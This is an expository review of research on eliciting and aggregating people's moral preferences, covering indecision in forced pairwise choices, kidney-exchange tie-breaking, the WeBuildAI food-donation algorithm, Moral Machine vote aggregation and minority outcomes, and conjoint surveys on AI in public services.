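People may change their answers to close questions because they had no clear preference. They may be indifferent, with little reason to prefer either option, or in conflict, with strong reasons for both. A forced choice records a preference in either case. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) illustrates the two states with a runaway trolley. Someone deciding whether it should hit a plastic bag or an old sandwich is indifferent, while someone choosing between their mother and 1,000 strangers is in conflict.

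Flanigan and Si add up the reasons for each option separately. A person is indifferent if the two totals together fall below a threshold. The person is in conflict if the combined total is large enough but the gap between the two is too small a share of it. With both thresholds at 0.25, three invented pairs of kidney patients might look like this:

| Reasons for A | Reasons for B | Difference | State | Chooses A if forced |
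|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.05 | Indifference | 62% |
| 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 | Conflict | 62% |
| 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.35 | Prefers A | 97% |

The last column comes from a Bradley–Terry model that multiplies the difference by 10, as in Flanigan and Si's simulations. The model uses only the difference, so it treats the first two pairs identically. A hospital could toss a coin over the first pair without troubling anyone, but someone torn over the second might want a doctor to find out more about both patients.

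Indifferent people can also decide a vote. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) imagines three residents choosing between planting trees and building a playground. Anna prefers the trees, and the other two don't mind. If each has to name one project, the other two may both name the playground, which then wins although nobody prefers it. Gerasimou also let 138 people choose between gift cards that they could receive. When there were two options, they selected both 16% of the time.

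### What people do when they can toss a coin

If undecided people picked at random, their answers would favour neither side in a large survey. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) tested whether they do pick at random. American workers on Mechanical Turk judged 15 pairs of kidney patients, who differed in age, drinking and number of dependent children. One group of 62 could answer "flip a coin", while another group of 60 had to choose a patient.

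| | More popular patient | Less popular patient | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin available | 581 | 74 | 275 |
| Forced choice | 751 | 149 | – |

Researchers could discard the coin answers, which would give the more popular patient 89% of the rest, or count each one as half a vote for each patient, which would give 77%. The forced group's figure was 83%, and McElfresh and colleagues found that it differed significantly from both. Their test treated each person's 15 answers as independent, so it somewhat overstates the certainty of this result.

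Assuming the two groups held the same views, people who would have tossed a coin chose the more popular patient about 71% of the time when forced to choose, so they evidently had leanings. They may not have been conflicted, though, because someone who thinks two patients are almost equal may prefer to toss a coin but still follow a slight leaning when that option is unavailable.

Undecided people's leanings varied from question to question, a difference that could not be seen from the forced answers alone. On one question, 35 of the 62 people given the option to toss a coin did so, yet 54 of the 60 in the forced group chose the same patient. On another, the group with the coin option favoured one patient by 31 to 5, but the forced group split only 38 to 22, so the undecided people probably leaned the other way.

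McElfresh and colleagues also describe two patients who need a kidney and are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. Respondents who had to pick a patient overwhelmingly chose the lighter drinker, but most of those who were allowed to toss a coin chose to do that instead. A machine that followed the forced answers would always give the kidney to the lighter drinker, even though most people wanted both patients to have the same chance.

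### Rules for when people are undecided

McElfresh and colleagues wrote down five rules that might describe when a person is undecided. Each assumes that the person attaches a value to every patient and has a threshold, λ:

| Reason for indecision | The person is undecided when |
|---|---|
| Small difference | The two values differ by less than λ |
| Large difference | The two values differ by more than λ |
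| Both poor | Both values are below λ |
| Both good | Both values are above λ |
| Conflict | Neither patient is better on every attribute by at least λ |

Take the small-difference rule with λ = 1, and suppose someone values patient A at 5 and patient B at 4.5. The gap of 0.5 is below the threshold, so this person would normally toss a coin. To allow for some randomness, McElfresh and colleagues give each answer a score. Here A scores 0.5, B scores −0.5 and the coin scores 1, the value of λ. The chance of each answer is proportional to the exponential of its score:

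- A: 1.65 / 4.97 = 33%
- B: 0.61 / 4.97 = 12%
- Coin: 2.72 / 4.97 = 55%

Without the coin, this person might reconsider until they preferred one patient, and would then choose A 73% of the time. Or they might pick at random whenever they felt undecided, and would then choose A about 60% of the time. The same values can therefore produce different forced answers, depending on how a person settles their indecision.

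In a second experiment, two groups of 132 people each judged 40 random pairs. McElfresh and colleagues excluded 26 people who could have tossed a coin but never did, then found the model that best fitted each of the other 106. The small-difference rule fitted best for 29 people, the both-good rule for 22, the large-difference rule for 11, the both-poor rule for 8 and the conflict rule for none. A neural network fitted best for 30 people, but its typical predictions on new questions were slightly worse than random guessing.

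McElfresh and colleagues conclude that people are undecided for different reasons, not only because the options are nearly equal. That is plausible, but the models were hard to tell apart with only 20 answers per person to fit them. On new questions, the small-difference rule typically gave a probability of 43% to the answer a person chose, compared with 41% for a standard model and 33% for guessing. In the forced group, the small-difference and large-difference rules predicted equally well, although they make opposite assumptions about when people hesitate, so one can learn very little from forced answers about why someone found a question difficult.

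### How people explain their choices

Interviews provide some of the missing reasons. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 20 Americans to imagine helping a hospital committee write its rules for allocating kidneys. Each participant judged three pairs of patients and explained their decisions aloud. Two of the pairs were the same for everyone and came from work by Boerstler and colleagues, who had found that people often changed their answers to them.

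In one pair, patient A had a dependent and would gain 10 years of life, while patient B had no dependents and would gain 20. Twelve of the 20 participants chose A. One of them explained that the 10 years could mean leaving behind a young adult rather than a child, then added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." In a survey, this answer would have looked the same as one given without hesitation.

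Most participants said that adding up weighted attributes described their thinking, but they could not give precise weights, and their explanations often contradicted that description. Half of them used thresholds or transformed an attribute in some other way. Some cared whether a patient had children, but not how many. Others counted time on the waiting list only once it approached five years, because they had learned that patients on dialysis live for 5 to 10 years on average.

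A weighted sum can get such a person's choices wrong. Suppose someone gives a patient 1 point for each year of life gained and 6 points for having any children. A model that has to use a fixed number of points per child might settle on 3:

| Patient | Person's own total | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years gained, one child | 10 + 6 = 16 | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| 8 years gained, two children | 8 + 6 = 14 | 8 + 6 = 14 |

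The person would choose the first patient, and the model would choose the second.

Participants also took shortcuts when a decision was hard. Some ignored small differences, such as two extra years on the waiting list. Some let a single attribute decide, and one of them said they did so out of indecision. Others counted the points in each patient's favour. The same choice could therefore come from a firm priority or from a need to finish the task.

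Six of the 20 people interviewed were unsure of their judgements, and some said more information about the patients might change their minds. During the interviews, four changed their view of whether an attribute mattered. One had dismissed the hours a patient could work after the transplant, but later treated them as a sign of quality of life. Flanigan and Si reanalysed the transcripts and found signs of indecision in 18 of the 20 interviews. They counted hedging and self-correction, which are common in ordinary speech, so this figure probably overstates how many people were torn. Both counts also come from pairs the researchers had chosen to be difficult.

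Thirteen participants thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted hospitals to use it cautiously and with substantial human oversight. Their worries included errors, bias and a lack of empathy. One participant liked the idea of following the computer's answer to avoid feeling guilty. Interviews with 20 people recruited online cannot show how common these views are, and people's stated reasons are not always their real ones. The interviews are better evidence of the different ways people reach a decision.

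### Wishes about the whole decision rule

Even someone who never hesitates may want something that a single comparison cannot reveal. Suppose a company's cars will face ten identical accidents, and in each the car must hit either a young person or an old one. Someone wants the cars to spare five of each, and objects equally to each further step away from an equal split.

When this person answers a survey question about one of the accidents, the answer depends on what the cars do in the other nine. This person would want the young person spared if the cars spare the young person in four or fewer of those, and the old person spared if they do so in five or more. Of the 512 ways to decide nine accidents, 256 call for sparing the young person in the tenth and 256 for sparing the old one. The question includes no information about the other nine, so the wish for equal shares gives no reason to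 answer either way.

This person might therefore answer at random, as would someone who did not care about age at all. Cars built on such answers would choose at random in every accident, and would spare the young in exactly five of the ten accidents only about a quarter of the time. If the person also had a faint preference for the young, every answer would be "young", and the cars would spare the young in all ten accidents, which is as far from an equal split as possible.

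Flanigan and Si prove that when the reasons balance exactly like this, researchers cannot learn how much the wish matters from single comparisons, however many they collect. The proof assumes that people don't pay special attention to any one way of deciding the other cases. A real respondent might assume that cars usually spare the young and answer "old" to compensate. That answer would contain some information, but researchers using a standard model would mistake it for a preference for the old.

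Such wishes are plausible. In the study by Paulo and colleagues, many people chose a car that alternated between two kinds of victim. Others may want a rule that never leaves one group with most of the harm, or that decides two cases the same way when they differ only in someone's race. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to describe in words how the whole rule should behave, then using comparisons to estimate how much each priority matters. They have not tested this on people, and the hard part would be turning someone's sentence about fairness into a formula that person would recognise.

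### What reported indecision could add

Flanigan and Si also used simulations to estimate how much forced answers distort the rule a computer learns. They created 40 simulated people, each with different weights for five attributes, and had a computer learn the weights from forced choices between two candidates for a scarce good. When undecided, the simulated people picked at random, followed their most important attribute, or chose the candidate most like themselves. The computer treated these answers the same as any others.

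| How undecided people chose | Average loss | Loss in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.5% | 21% |
| By their most important attribute | 1.1% | 17% |
| The candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average loss is the share of the benefit at stake that people missed because the computer had learned the wrong weights. It was small because most decisions were clear enough that the error did not change them. But some decisions were much worse than they could have been.

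The computer also learned faster when the simulated people could report indecision. With moderate thresholds, its average loss after 25 questions was 0.03% when it used these reports, 1.2% when people were always forced to choose, and 1.8% when it discarded every question on which they were undecided. A choice of A shows only that A is ahead, possibly by a lot, whereas a report of conflict shows that the two sides are nearly balanced. Letting people say which kind of indecision they felt made almost no difference.

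These results come from simulated people, and the set-up favours letting them report indecision because they were never wrong about being indifferent and the computer picked the most informative questions. Forced answers worked better when the simulated people were undecided about nearly everything. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might say they cannot decide just to avoid the effort.

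### The case for forcing an answer

A car about to crash has to do something, and a hospital that delays too long may waste the kidney. If respondents skip the hardest cases, the system's designer will have to decide them alone. The coin experiment also shows that undecided people often have a leaning, which a forced choice reveals.

An option not to choose may attract people who could have decided. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* mentions simpler mathematics as another motive for assuming that people always have a preference.

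The same 2018 paper describes experiments in which people's preferences changed with the wording of the options, which suggests that some people had no clear preference that could be simplified.

Researchers can attach a small financial penalty to declining to choose. In *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), people chose between lotteries for real money and could answer "I'm not choosing now", at the risk of losing up to 10% of their earnings. The researchers expected people to use this answer either because they had no favourite or because finding one was too much work. A small charge discourages people from declining just to avoid the work, but it cannot separate the two motives completely. A survey about imaginary patients also has no winnings from which to deduct a charge.

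The wording of the extra option matters too. "Flip a coin" is an instruction a hospital could carry out, so it may attract people who have firmly decided that a lottery is fair. McElfresh and colleagues suggest this explanation, and also that people may want to avoid responsibility. "I cannot decide" would be a clearer sign of indecision, though it would give the hospital no instruction. Some people torn between priorities may want a compromise instead. Choi and colleagues cite an experiment on war dilemmas in which 71% of 1,745 participants chose an intermediate option at least once. A compromise option would work for a divisible resource such as a food donation, but not for a kidney.

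Reports of indecision are most useful when a machine can pass a case to a person, as most interviewed participants wanted. Language models may not express indecision unprompted. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave models from 2024 and 2025 kidney dilemmas from earlier studies and found that they rarely chose a coin toss, even when it was available. Training on a small number of human decisions made the models express indecision more often, but still not in the same pattern as people.

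Researchers can record both indecision and a forced choice by first asking respondents whether they have a clear preference, and then asking all of them which way they lean. A car can act on the leanings in an emergency, and a hospital can use the answers about clear preference to identify cases that most people would rather leave to a doctor or a lottery.

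## Learning an allocation rule from people's choices and combining their votes

A hospital or charity that wants to act on people's choices needs a rule that covers cases nobody has judged and settles disagreements between respondents. Researchers have built such rules for allocating kidneys, distributing food donations and guiding self-driving cars. In their kidney study, Freedman and colleagues used the simplest method, a single set of scores to represent all respondents.

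### Breaking ties in a kidney exchange

A kidney exchange helps patients whose willing donor has an incompatible kidney. Two patient-donor pairs can swap donors if each donor is compatible with the other pair's patient. Three or four pairs can also swap in a loop. Surgeons perform all the operations at once, so that no donor can withdraw after their own patient has received a kidney. An algorithm searches the pool of pairs for the swaps that give the most patients a transplant.

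In a kidney exchange, several solutions can give kidneys to the same number of patients. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor with type B, while two other patients have type B and donors with type A. The first pair can swap with either of the others but not with both. Two people get kidneys either way, and a standard algorithm may leave out either of the type B patients. Freedman and colleagues used the public's preferences to choose between such patients.

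The table gives the results for the eight kinds of patient. Light drinkers had one drink per month and heavy drinkers five per day. "Cancer" means skin cancer in remission.

| Patient | How often respondents chose this patient | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 30, light drinker | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30, light drinker, cancer | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30, heavy drinker | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70, light drinker | 56% | 0.070 |
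| 30, heavy drinker, cancer | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70, light drinker, cancer | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70, heavy drinker | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70, heavy drinker, cancer | 6% | 0.003 |

These are Bradley–Terry scores in exponential form, so the predicted share of respondents who prefer one kind of patient to another is the first kind's score divided by the sum of both scores. For the top two rows, this gives 1 / 1.236, or 81%.

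Freedman and colleagues also fitted a version in which each attribute always has the same effect. Their table seems to list the resulting scores against the wrong patients, because the scores fit such a model only in a different order. In that order, they give the same ranking of the eight kinds of patient as the table above, so simply adding the attributes' effects works well here.

The researchers simulated five years of daily matching, 20 times with each algorithm. They assumed that half of the planned transplants would fall through, since many do in reality. Both algorithms matched about 61.7% of pairs. Without the scores, every kind of patient had roughly this chance of a match, but using the scores only to break ties made the top-ranked kind nearly twice as likely to get a match as the bottom-ranked kind.

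Nearly all of this difference was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Other pairs found a match at about the same high rate whatever their score. So if a hospital used these weights, the public's view of drinking and age would mostly affect patients whose chances were already poor because of blood type.

The gaps between the scores are harder to defend than their order. The top score is more than four times the second, but respondents did not say that saving the first patient was worth four times as much. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) call this arguably the main limitation of the kidney study. Freedman and colleagues shared the worry and tried evenly spaced weights from 1 down to 0.993, but this hardly changed who got a match.

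The gaps can still matter when a tie involves several patients. For example, one solution might help one patient of the top-ranked kind and one of the bottom-ranked kind, while another helps two patients of the second-ranked kind. The first solution wins under the original scores, by 1.003 to 0.472, but the second wins under the evenly spaced weights, by 1.998 to 1.993. The simulations suggest that such cases were rare or balanced out, but anyone running a real exchange with more kinds of patient would need to check whether that still holds.

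Existing exchanges also give some patients priority. According to Freedman and colleagues, committees often set the weights in an ad hoc and opaque way. A survey would at least make the origin of the weights clear, but the result would depend on who took it. Keswani and colleagues cite research by Krütli and others, who found that ethicists, health professionals and the general public preferred significantly different organ allocation policies.

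### A separate model for each person

412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from shops and caterers, and volunteers drive it to food pantries, shelters and similar organisations. Its dispatchers used to choose every recipient by hand. A dispatcher sometimes handled more than 100 donations in a day, and dispatchers often chose whichever recipient was convenient. As a result, 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations.

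*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year of work with the charity's employees, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations to build an algorithm for these decisions. The participants had to weigh need against distance. Donors are often in wealthier areas, so always choosing the nearest recipient would save volunteers time but send less food to poor neighbourhoods.

Each participant compared 40 to 50 random pairs of possible recipients. The recipients differed in travel time, number of clients, local income, local poverty, access to fresh food, and how recently and how often they had received donations. The type of food also varied. The researchers used these choices to estimate a separate set of weights for each person.

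Fifteen participants also wrote their own rule by giving points to each factor, and most of them then answered another 50 to 100 questions to update the learned model. The researchers tested both the rule and the model on 50 new pairs. Across the 14 people with complete results, the learned model predicted 83% of choices on average, and the handwritten rule predicted 78%. For many people, the learned model was also the more recent of the two.

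When the researchers showed them both models without saying which was which, ten of the fifteen preferred the learned one. One of the others kept his handwritten rule, though it predicted his choices less well (76% against 90%), because he thought a policy should follow from principles, not from case-by-case decisions. An employee found that the comparisons made her think about daily problems such as driving time, while writing a rule made her think about poverty and income. She chose the learned model, but her practical judgements were not obviously a better guide than her ideals to what the charity should do.

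For each donation, the computer uses every person's model to rank all the possible recipients. It combines the rankings with the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points based on its position in each ranking. With five options, a voter's first choice gets 4 points, the second 3, and so on down to 0 for the last. A dispatcher sees the twelve recipients with the most points and makes the final decision.

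The votes were weighted by role, as all but one of the participants thought they should be. The participants' average answers gave 46% of the votes to the charity's employees, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Since the group included three employees and eight recipient organisations, each employee's model counted about five times as much as each recipient's.

No model represented the people who eat the food. Lee and colleagues explain that the charity had no contact details for them and that they generally knew nothing about the delivery process, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. That was sensible for a first trial, but the clients are the people most affected by where the food goes, and they don't need to understand dispatching to have a view on whether it should go to the poorest areas.

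### The comparison with past practice

Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on 1,760 donations that dispatchers had allocated between March and August 2018:

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per recipient organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Share going to the half that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
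| Median household income in the recipient's area | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread the food more evenly than the dispatchers did, sent somewhat more to poor areas, and shortened the drives. The even spread alone is weak evidence for the voting method, because choosing recipients at random spread the food more evenly still. On the Gini index, where 0 means everyone receives the same amount and 100 means one organisation receives everything, dispatchers scored 68, the algorithm 42 and random choice 32. But unlike the algorithm, random choice takes no account of need or distance.

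The comparison may be biased in the algorithm's favour. The simulation took into account opening hours and which types of food each organisation accepted, but dispatchers may also have known that a pantry was full or short of staff that day. The simulation also sent every donation to the organisation the algorithm chose, while in practice a dispatcher can pick a different one.

All the participants said the charity's openness and attention to fairness had increased their trust in it and in the algorithm. Eight became more sympathetic to the charity, some because they had learned how hard the decisions were. The process also showed employees that they had been wrong to assume volunteers cared mostly about short drives. Some volunteers gave need as much weight as travel time, and one employee suggested the charity had mainly been hearing from those who complained.

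Seeing other people's models did not always build trust. One volunteer thought the algorithm was fair but trusted the charity less after learning that its employees gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food. Nearly everyone was glad that a human would make the final decision.

These opinions come from volunteers who spent hours with the researchers. One said he found the algorithm fair because he had come to know and trust the people building it. An organisation that only received a letter about the new system might view it less favourably.

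### Letting an algorithm choose the questions

Some participants in the food project answered well over 100 questions. An algorithm can reduce this number by choosing each question based on the person's earlier answers. Caroline Johnston and colleagues applied this idea to decisions about which patients should get scarce hospital resources during the COVID-19 pandemic. Their respondents compared pairs of allocation policies with different effects on people's welfare, according to Keswani and colleagues. Comparing whole policies lets respondents judge the overall pattern of who benefits.

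Suppose a researcher wants to know how many extra years of life would outweigh a patient having a child, and knows the number is between 0 and 16. The most informative first question compares a patient who has a child with a childless one who would gain 8 more years. If the respondent chooses the parent, the number must be above 8, so the next question uses 12 years. Each answer halves the range, and after four questions it is 1 year wide. Four questions with random numbers of years would leave a range of more than 5 years on average.

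This efficiency depends on reliable answers and a correct model. Suppose the true figure is 6 years, but the respondent chooses the parent in the first question by mistake. The simple procedure above will then ask only about numbers between 8 and 16, so it can never find the true figure. Better algorithms allow for mistakes and can return to the lower half, but they need extra questions. Random questions cover the whole range from the start.

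Algorithms also tend to choose close cases, because a researcher can usually predict the answers to easy ones. Boerstler and colleagues found people's answers least stable in close cases. For *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024), Keswani and others simulated respondents whose answers were unstable or noisy, or did not fit the assumed model. In some of these conditions, choosing the questions by algorithm worked no better than choosing them at random, or worked worse. It still worked when the instability was small and the model approximately right.

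A designer can guard against this by including some random questions. If the learned model predicts the answers to these much worse than expected, it probably leaves out something about how the person decides.

### Averaging, ranking and majority vote

In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) use the term "virtual democracy" for systems that predict each person's preferences and count the predictions as votes. The food charity's algorithm is one example. Such a system lets people influence thousands of decisions without voting on each one. A group may also decide better than any of its members if their individual mistakes cancel out.

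The largest such system came from the Moral Machine. Noothigattu and colleagues used 18.3 million choices by 1.3 million players to estimate each player's weights for 23 features of an accident, then averaged the weights across players into a single set. With a single set, a car can score each possible outcome and choose the highest in the moment before a crash, which would not be possible with 1.3 million separate models. The researchers intended the car to do this only when it could not avoid the dilemma and the law did not settle what to do.

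The results can depend on how a system combines its voters' preferences. Imagine three voters deciding which of five food pantries should receive a donation. Two of them care only about need, and the third cares only about a short drive. Need and closeness are on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Pantry | Need | Closeness | Position in the three rankings | Borda points | Score with averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
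| A | 10 | 1 | 1st, 1st, 5th | 8 | 7.0 |
| B | 9 | 9 | 2nd, 2nd, 1st | 10 | 9.0 |
| C | 6 | 7 | 3rd, 3rd, 2nd | 7 | 6.3 |
| D | 5 | 6 | 4th, 4th, 3rd | 4 | 5.3 |
| E | 4 | 5 | 5th, 5th, 4th | 1 | 4.3 |

Pantry A wins under majority rule, since two of the three voters prefer it to every other pantry. Pantry B, which nobody ranks below second, wins under the Borda count. B also wins if the voters' weights are averaged. The average weights are two-thirds for need and one-third for closeness, so B scores (2 × 9 + 9) / 3 = 9 and A scores (2 × 10 + 1) / 3 = 7.

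Suppose the computer's estimate for one of the voters who care only about need is slightly wrong, and gives closeness a fifth of the weight. This voter's predicted scores then put B ahead of A, by 9.0 to 8.2. This one error switches the majority-rule winner from A to B, while the Borda count still chooses B, now by 11 points to 7. Swapping any two pantries that are next to each other in any one of the three rankings would leave B with the most points.

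Kahng and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If one option's average Borda score is far enough ahead of another's, the probability that prediction errors reverse their order falls exponentially as the number of voters grows. For a broad family of rules based on pairwise majorities, they construct elections in which such errors would very probably make an option with a large majority lose.

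The example shows why. The voters who favour A rank it right next to B, so a small error can reverse the two. The voter who favours B ranks A last, so only a very large error could move A above B. Errors therefore take votes from A much more often than they add them, and adding more voters of both kinds does not help.

Kahng and colleagues argue that the Borda count is also easier to explain, because a dispatcher can see a recipient's average position among each group of stakeholders, but they do not claim that it is the fairest rule. One drawback is that the result can depend on options that have no chance of winning. If the charity removed pantries C, D and E, A would beat B by two votes to one, even though nobody had changed their mind. A charity using this rule therefore has to choose carefully which recipients to list.

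In the Moral Machine system, the choice of voting rule makes no practical difference, because averaging everyone's weights into one model already resolves the disagreements between voters. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that all the common voting rules then accept the option with the highest score as a winner.

They also checked how much information the averaging loses by comparing the averaged model's choice with the result of a Borda count based on the individual models in 3,000 test cases. The two agreed in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% of cases with ten. The average is therefore a good summary of the individual models, but this comparison didn't test whether those models describe the players accurately.

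There is reason to doubt that they do, because the average player had answered only 14 questions involving 23 features. In a simulation with 20 features, Noothigattu and colleagues found that models based on 30 answers per voter picked the right winner out of five options 74.6% of the time. They expect much of the error to cancel out across a million players. They also mention later work that improved the predictions by assuming players' weights come from a common distribution, so that everyone's answers help estimate each person's weights.

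### What happens to a minority

Averaging led to a compromise that suited everyone in the pantry example, but it does not always do so. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) examine a population of two groups, with identical preferences within each, and calculate how often the smaller group gets its way when the two disagree. They find that it wins a smaller share of these disputes than its share of the population, and that the shortfall grows as the groups' preferences move further apart.

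The following figures are for a minority of one-third. They assume that both groups' weights are equally strong and that no kind of case is more common than any other:

| Share of cases on which the groups disagree | Share of these the minority wins |
|---|---|
| 33% | 32% |
| 50% | 30% |
| 67% | 25% |
| 83% | 16% |
| 100% | 0% |

When a minority wants exactly the opposite of what the majority wants, its weights only bring the average closer to zero. If two-thirds of people give a feature a weight of +1 and one-third give it −1, the average is +1/3, and a car or a charity using that average would make the same decisions as if the minority did not exist.

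Averaging still lets the minority win more often than a majority vote on each case would. With two options and two unanimous groups, the smaller group would lose every disputed vote. So the figures count against averaging only if a minority should win a share of disputes proportional to its size. That standard seems reasonable for food deliveries, where a charity can satisfy different people on different days. It is less clear for car accidents, because a proportional system would sometimes kill a person whom most people would have saved.

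Feffer and colleagues also consider people who misreport their preferences to influence the average. If each side keeps adjusting its answers to the other's, they may never reach a stable outcome. Whenever they do, the majority wins every dispute, because it can cancel out whatever the minority reports and still have enough weight left to turn the average its way.

Such manipulation takes coordination, which seems unlikely among people playing an online game. It would be easier in a small organisation where everyone knows their answers will determine who gets what. The food charity's three employees held 46% of the votes and could have agreed on their answers in advance, though there is no sign that they did.

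Feffer and colleagues discuss two alternatives. One is to pick a person at random for each case and follow that person's model. A group that makes up a third of the people then wins a third of the disputes on average, and nobody gains by lying about their preferences. But identical cases can be decided differently, and the method doesn't take compromises into account. In the pantry example, it would choose A two-thirds of the time, although B is the best or nearly the best choice for everyone.

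The other alternative replaces the average with some kind of median, the middle value when all the answers are in order. Exaggerating does not move a median, so this discourages false answers. But it doesn't help the minority in the two-group example, because the middle person always belongs to the majority.

Some voting rules instead aim to give each group influence across a series of decisions in proportion to its size. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) tests such rules on Moral Machine data, with a model of each country as a voter. Each simulation has 100 rounds, and in each round every country votes for its favourite of 100 options. The paper warns that its results do not show that these models could be used in practice.

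None of these methods can distinguish minority preferences that deserve influence from those that don't. If a tenth of voters wanted to favour patients of their own race, a proportional rule would let them decide some cases. A hospital can prevent this by leaving race out of the patient descriptions, as Freedman and colleagues did, although other attributes may still be linked to race. Many protections for minorities therefore depend on what the designer decides before anyone votes.

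### From demonstrations to use

The food charity's system came the closest of these to everyday use. Lee and colleagues built it into the software that 412 Food Rescue already used to manage its contacts, and Kahng and colleagues describe it as implemented. But the comparison with dispatchers was a simulation based on past records, so it does not measure any change in real deliveries.

The kidney weights have been used only on simulated patients. The Moral Machine voting system is a working program, but Noothigattu and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept and tested it on stored data, not in a car. They acknowledge that its features may be contentious, since the list includes gender and profession but no probabilities or degrees of injury. The COVID-19 project was a way to learn people's priorities, and a hospital would still have had to decide whether and how to use them.

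Research since 2025 has continued to use the older data. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* applies its models of 137 countries to 10,000 random dilemmas and compares the resulting choices with those of possible policies. It draws the features of each outcome at random from a continuous range, so many of these dilemmas could not correspond to any real accident. This is useful for studying voting methods, but it provides little evidence of what people in these countries would accept on their roads.

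Flanigan and Si cite a 2026 paper by Ge and colleagues, which shows that a few comparisons per person may not tell a planner concerned with inequality enough about a population. The same total, such as the Moral Machine's 53% for staying on course, can come from a mild preference that everyone shares or from two firmly opposed groups. If each person answers only once, a planner can't tell whether there is a minority to protect.

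## Conjoint experiments on algorithms in public services

In the experiments described so far, respondents mostly chose who should survive an accident or receive a scarce good. Researchers who study public services usually ask people to compare whole decision procedures instead, such as two systems for issuing work visas.

Each profile describes a system, and its attributes can include who makes the decision, how often it is right, what it costs, who may inspect the algorithm, what happens to personal data and whether anyone can challenge the result.

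### Visas and parking permits

Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, surveyed 2,143 people in December 2019, using a sample that mirrored the UK population. A display error left them with usable data from 1,958, after the loss of 185. Everyone compared five pairs of systems for deciding on work visas and five pairs for residents' parking permits. The researchers randomly assigned two versions of the parking questions. In one, permits depended on where people lived and the council had little discretion, while in the other, permits depended on need and caring responsibilities and the council had a lot of discretion.

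Every system used AI, and respondents had to choose one of the two. These are the main average effects, in percentage points:

| Change in the system | Visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate instead of 80% | +8 | +7 | +4 |
| 99% accurate instead of 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Costs £100 instead of £10 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| Costs £1,000 instead of £10 | −20 | – | – |
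| No appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| Personal data not shared | – | +7 | +8 |
| Private developer instead of government | −5 | – | – |
| No information about the algorithm | −3 | −5 | −3 |
| Official makes 75% of the decision instead of none | +4 | +3 | +1 |

Human involvement had little effect on which systems respondents chose. For visas, having an official make three-quarters of the decision raised a system's chance of being chosen by 4 percentage points. Raising accuracy from 80% to 90% had about twice that effect. People who like to deal with officials in person or by phone chose visa systems with no human involvement 47% of the time and those with the most involvement 54% of the time, but the level of involvement hardly mattered to people who prefer to use an app.

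Horvath and colleagues expected human involvement to make up for other faults, such as a high price or low accuracy. Only one of the 66 such combinations they tested was significant at the 5% level, fewer than the three or so that chance alone would produce.

They also report that when the council had much discretion over parking permits, respondents preferred to cap human involvement at 25%. The evidence for this is thin. The 25% level gained 4 points over full automation, a difference significant only at the 10% level, while the 50% and 75% levels gained 1 point each. If the preference is real, it would be an interesting exception, because one might expect people to want a human to judge who needs a permit.

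Horvath and colleagues emphasise accuracy and cost, but the right to appeal also mattered a great deal. In the last column of the table, removing it reduced support for a system slightly more than lowering accuracy from 99% to 80% did. People may value appeals because appeals correct mistakes, or because they think everyone deserves a hearing, but their choices cannot show which reason applies.

Respondents also rated each system's fairness on a seven-point scale, and cost affected these ratings less than it affected their choices. For parking permits, a price of £100 instead of £10 put off more people than having no appeal did, but the two lowered fairness ratings by about the same amount. Many people evidently chose the cheaper system without thinking it much fairer, so a council that treated the choices as judgements of legitimacy would give too much weight to price.

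### Performance against transparency

In *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement in citizens' perception*, König, Felfeli and colleagues (2022) examined how much performance people would give up for accountability. They recruited about 600 people in Germany for a study of algorithms that predict burglaries, then 2,661 for another that added algorithms that predict skin cancer. Each person made ten choices, each time picking one of two algorithms or no algorithm.

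The algorithms differed in four attributes:

- **Performance:** the true positive rate, which is the share of all burglaries or cancers that the algorithm predicts.
- **Transparency:** only the software company knows how the algorithm works, the organisation using it has some insight, or independent experts test it thoroughly.
- **Stakeholder involvement:** stakeholders have no say, give their opinion, or must consent.
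- **Cost:** €6, €12 or €18 per household per year.

König and colleagues fitted a model that works like the Bradley–Terry model, with a score for each algorithm. In the burglary study, each percentage point of the true positive rate added about 0.15 to the score, and giving the police some insight into the algorithm added as much as about 4.5 percentage points would. Suppose algorithm A predicts 15% of burglaries but only its maker understands it, while algorithm B predicts 10% and the police have some insight into it. A gains 5 × 0.15, or 0.75, for performance, and B gains 4.5 × 0.15, or about 0.68, for transparency. Of the people who choose one of the two, about 52% should choose A.

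Respondents valued thorough testing by independent experts no more than giving the police some insight into the algorithm, and they valued asking stakeholders for their consent no more than asking for their opinion. They may have thought that any openness was enough, or they may not have understood the differences.

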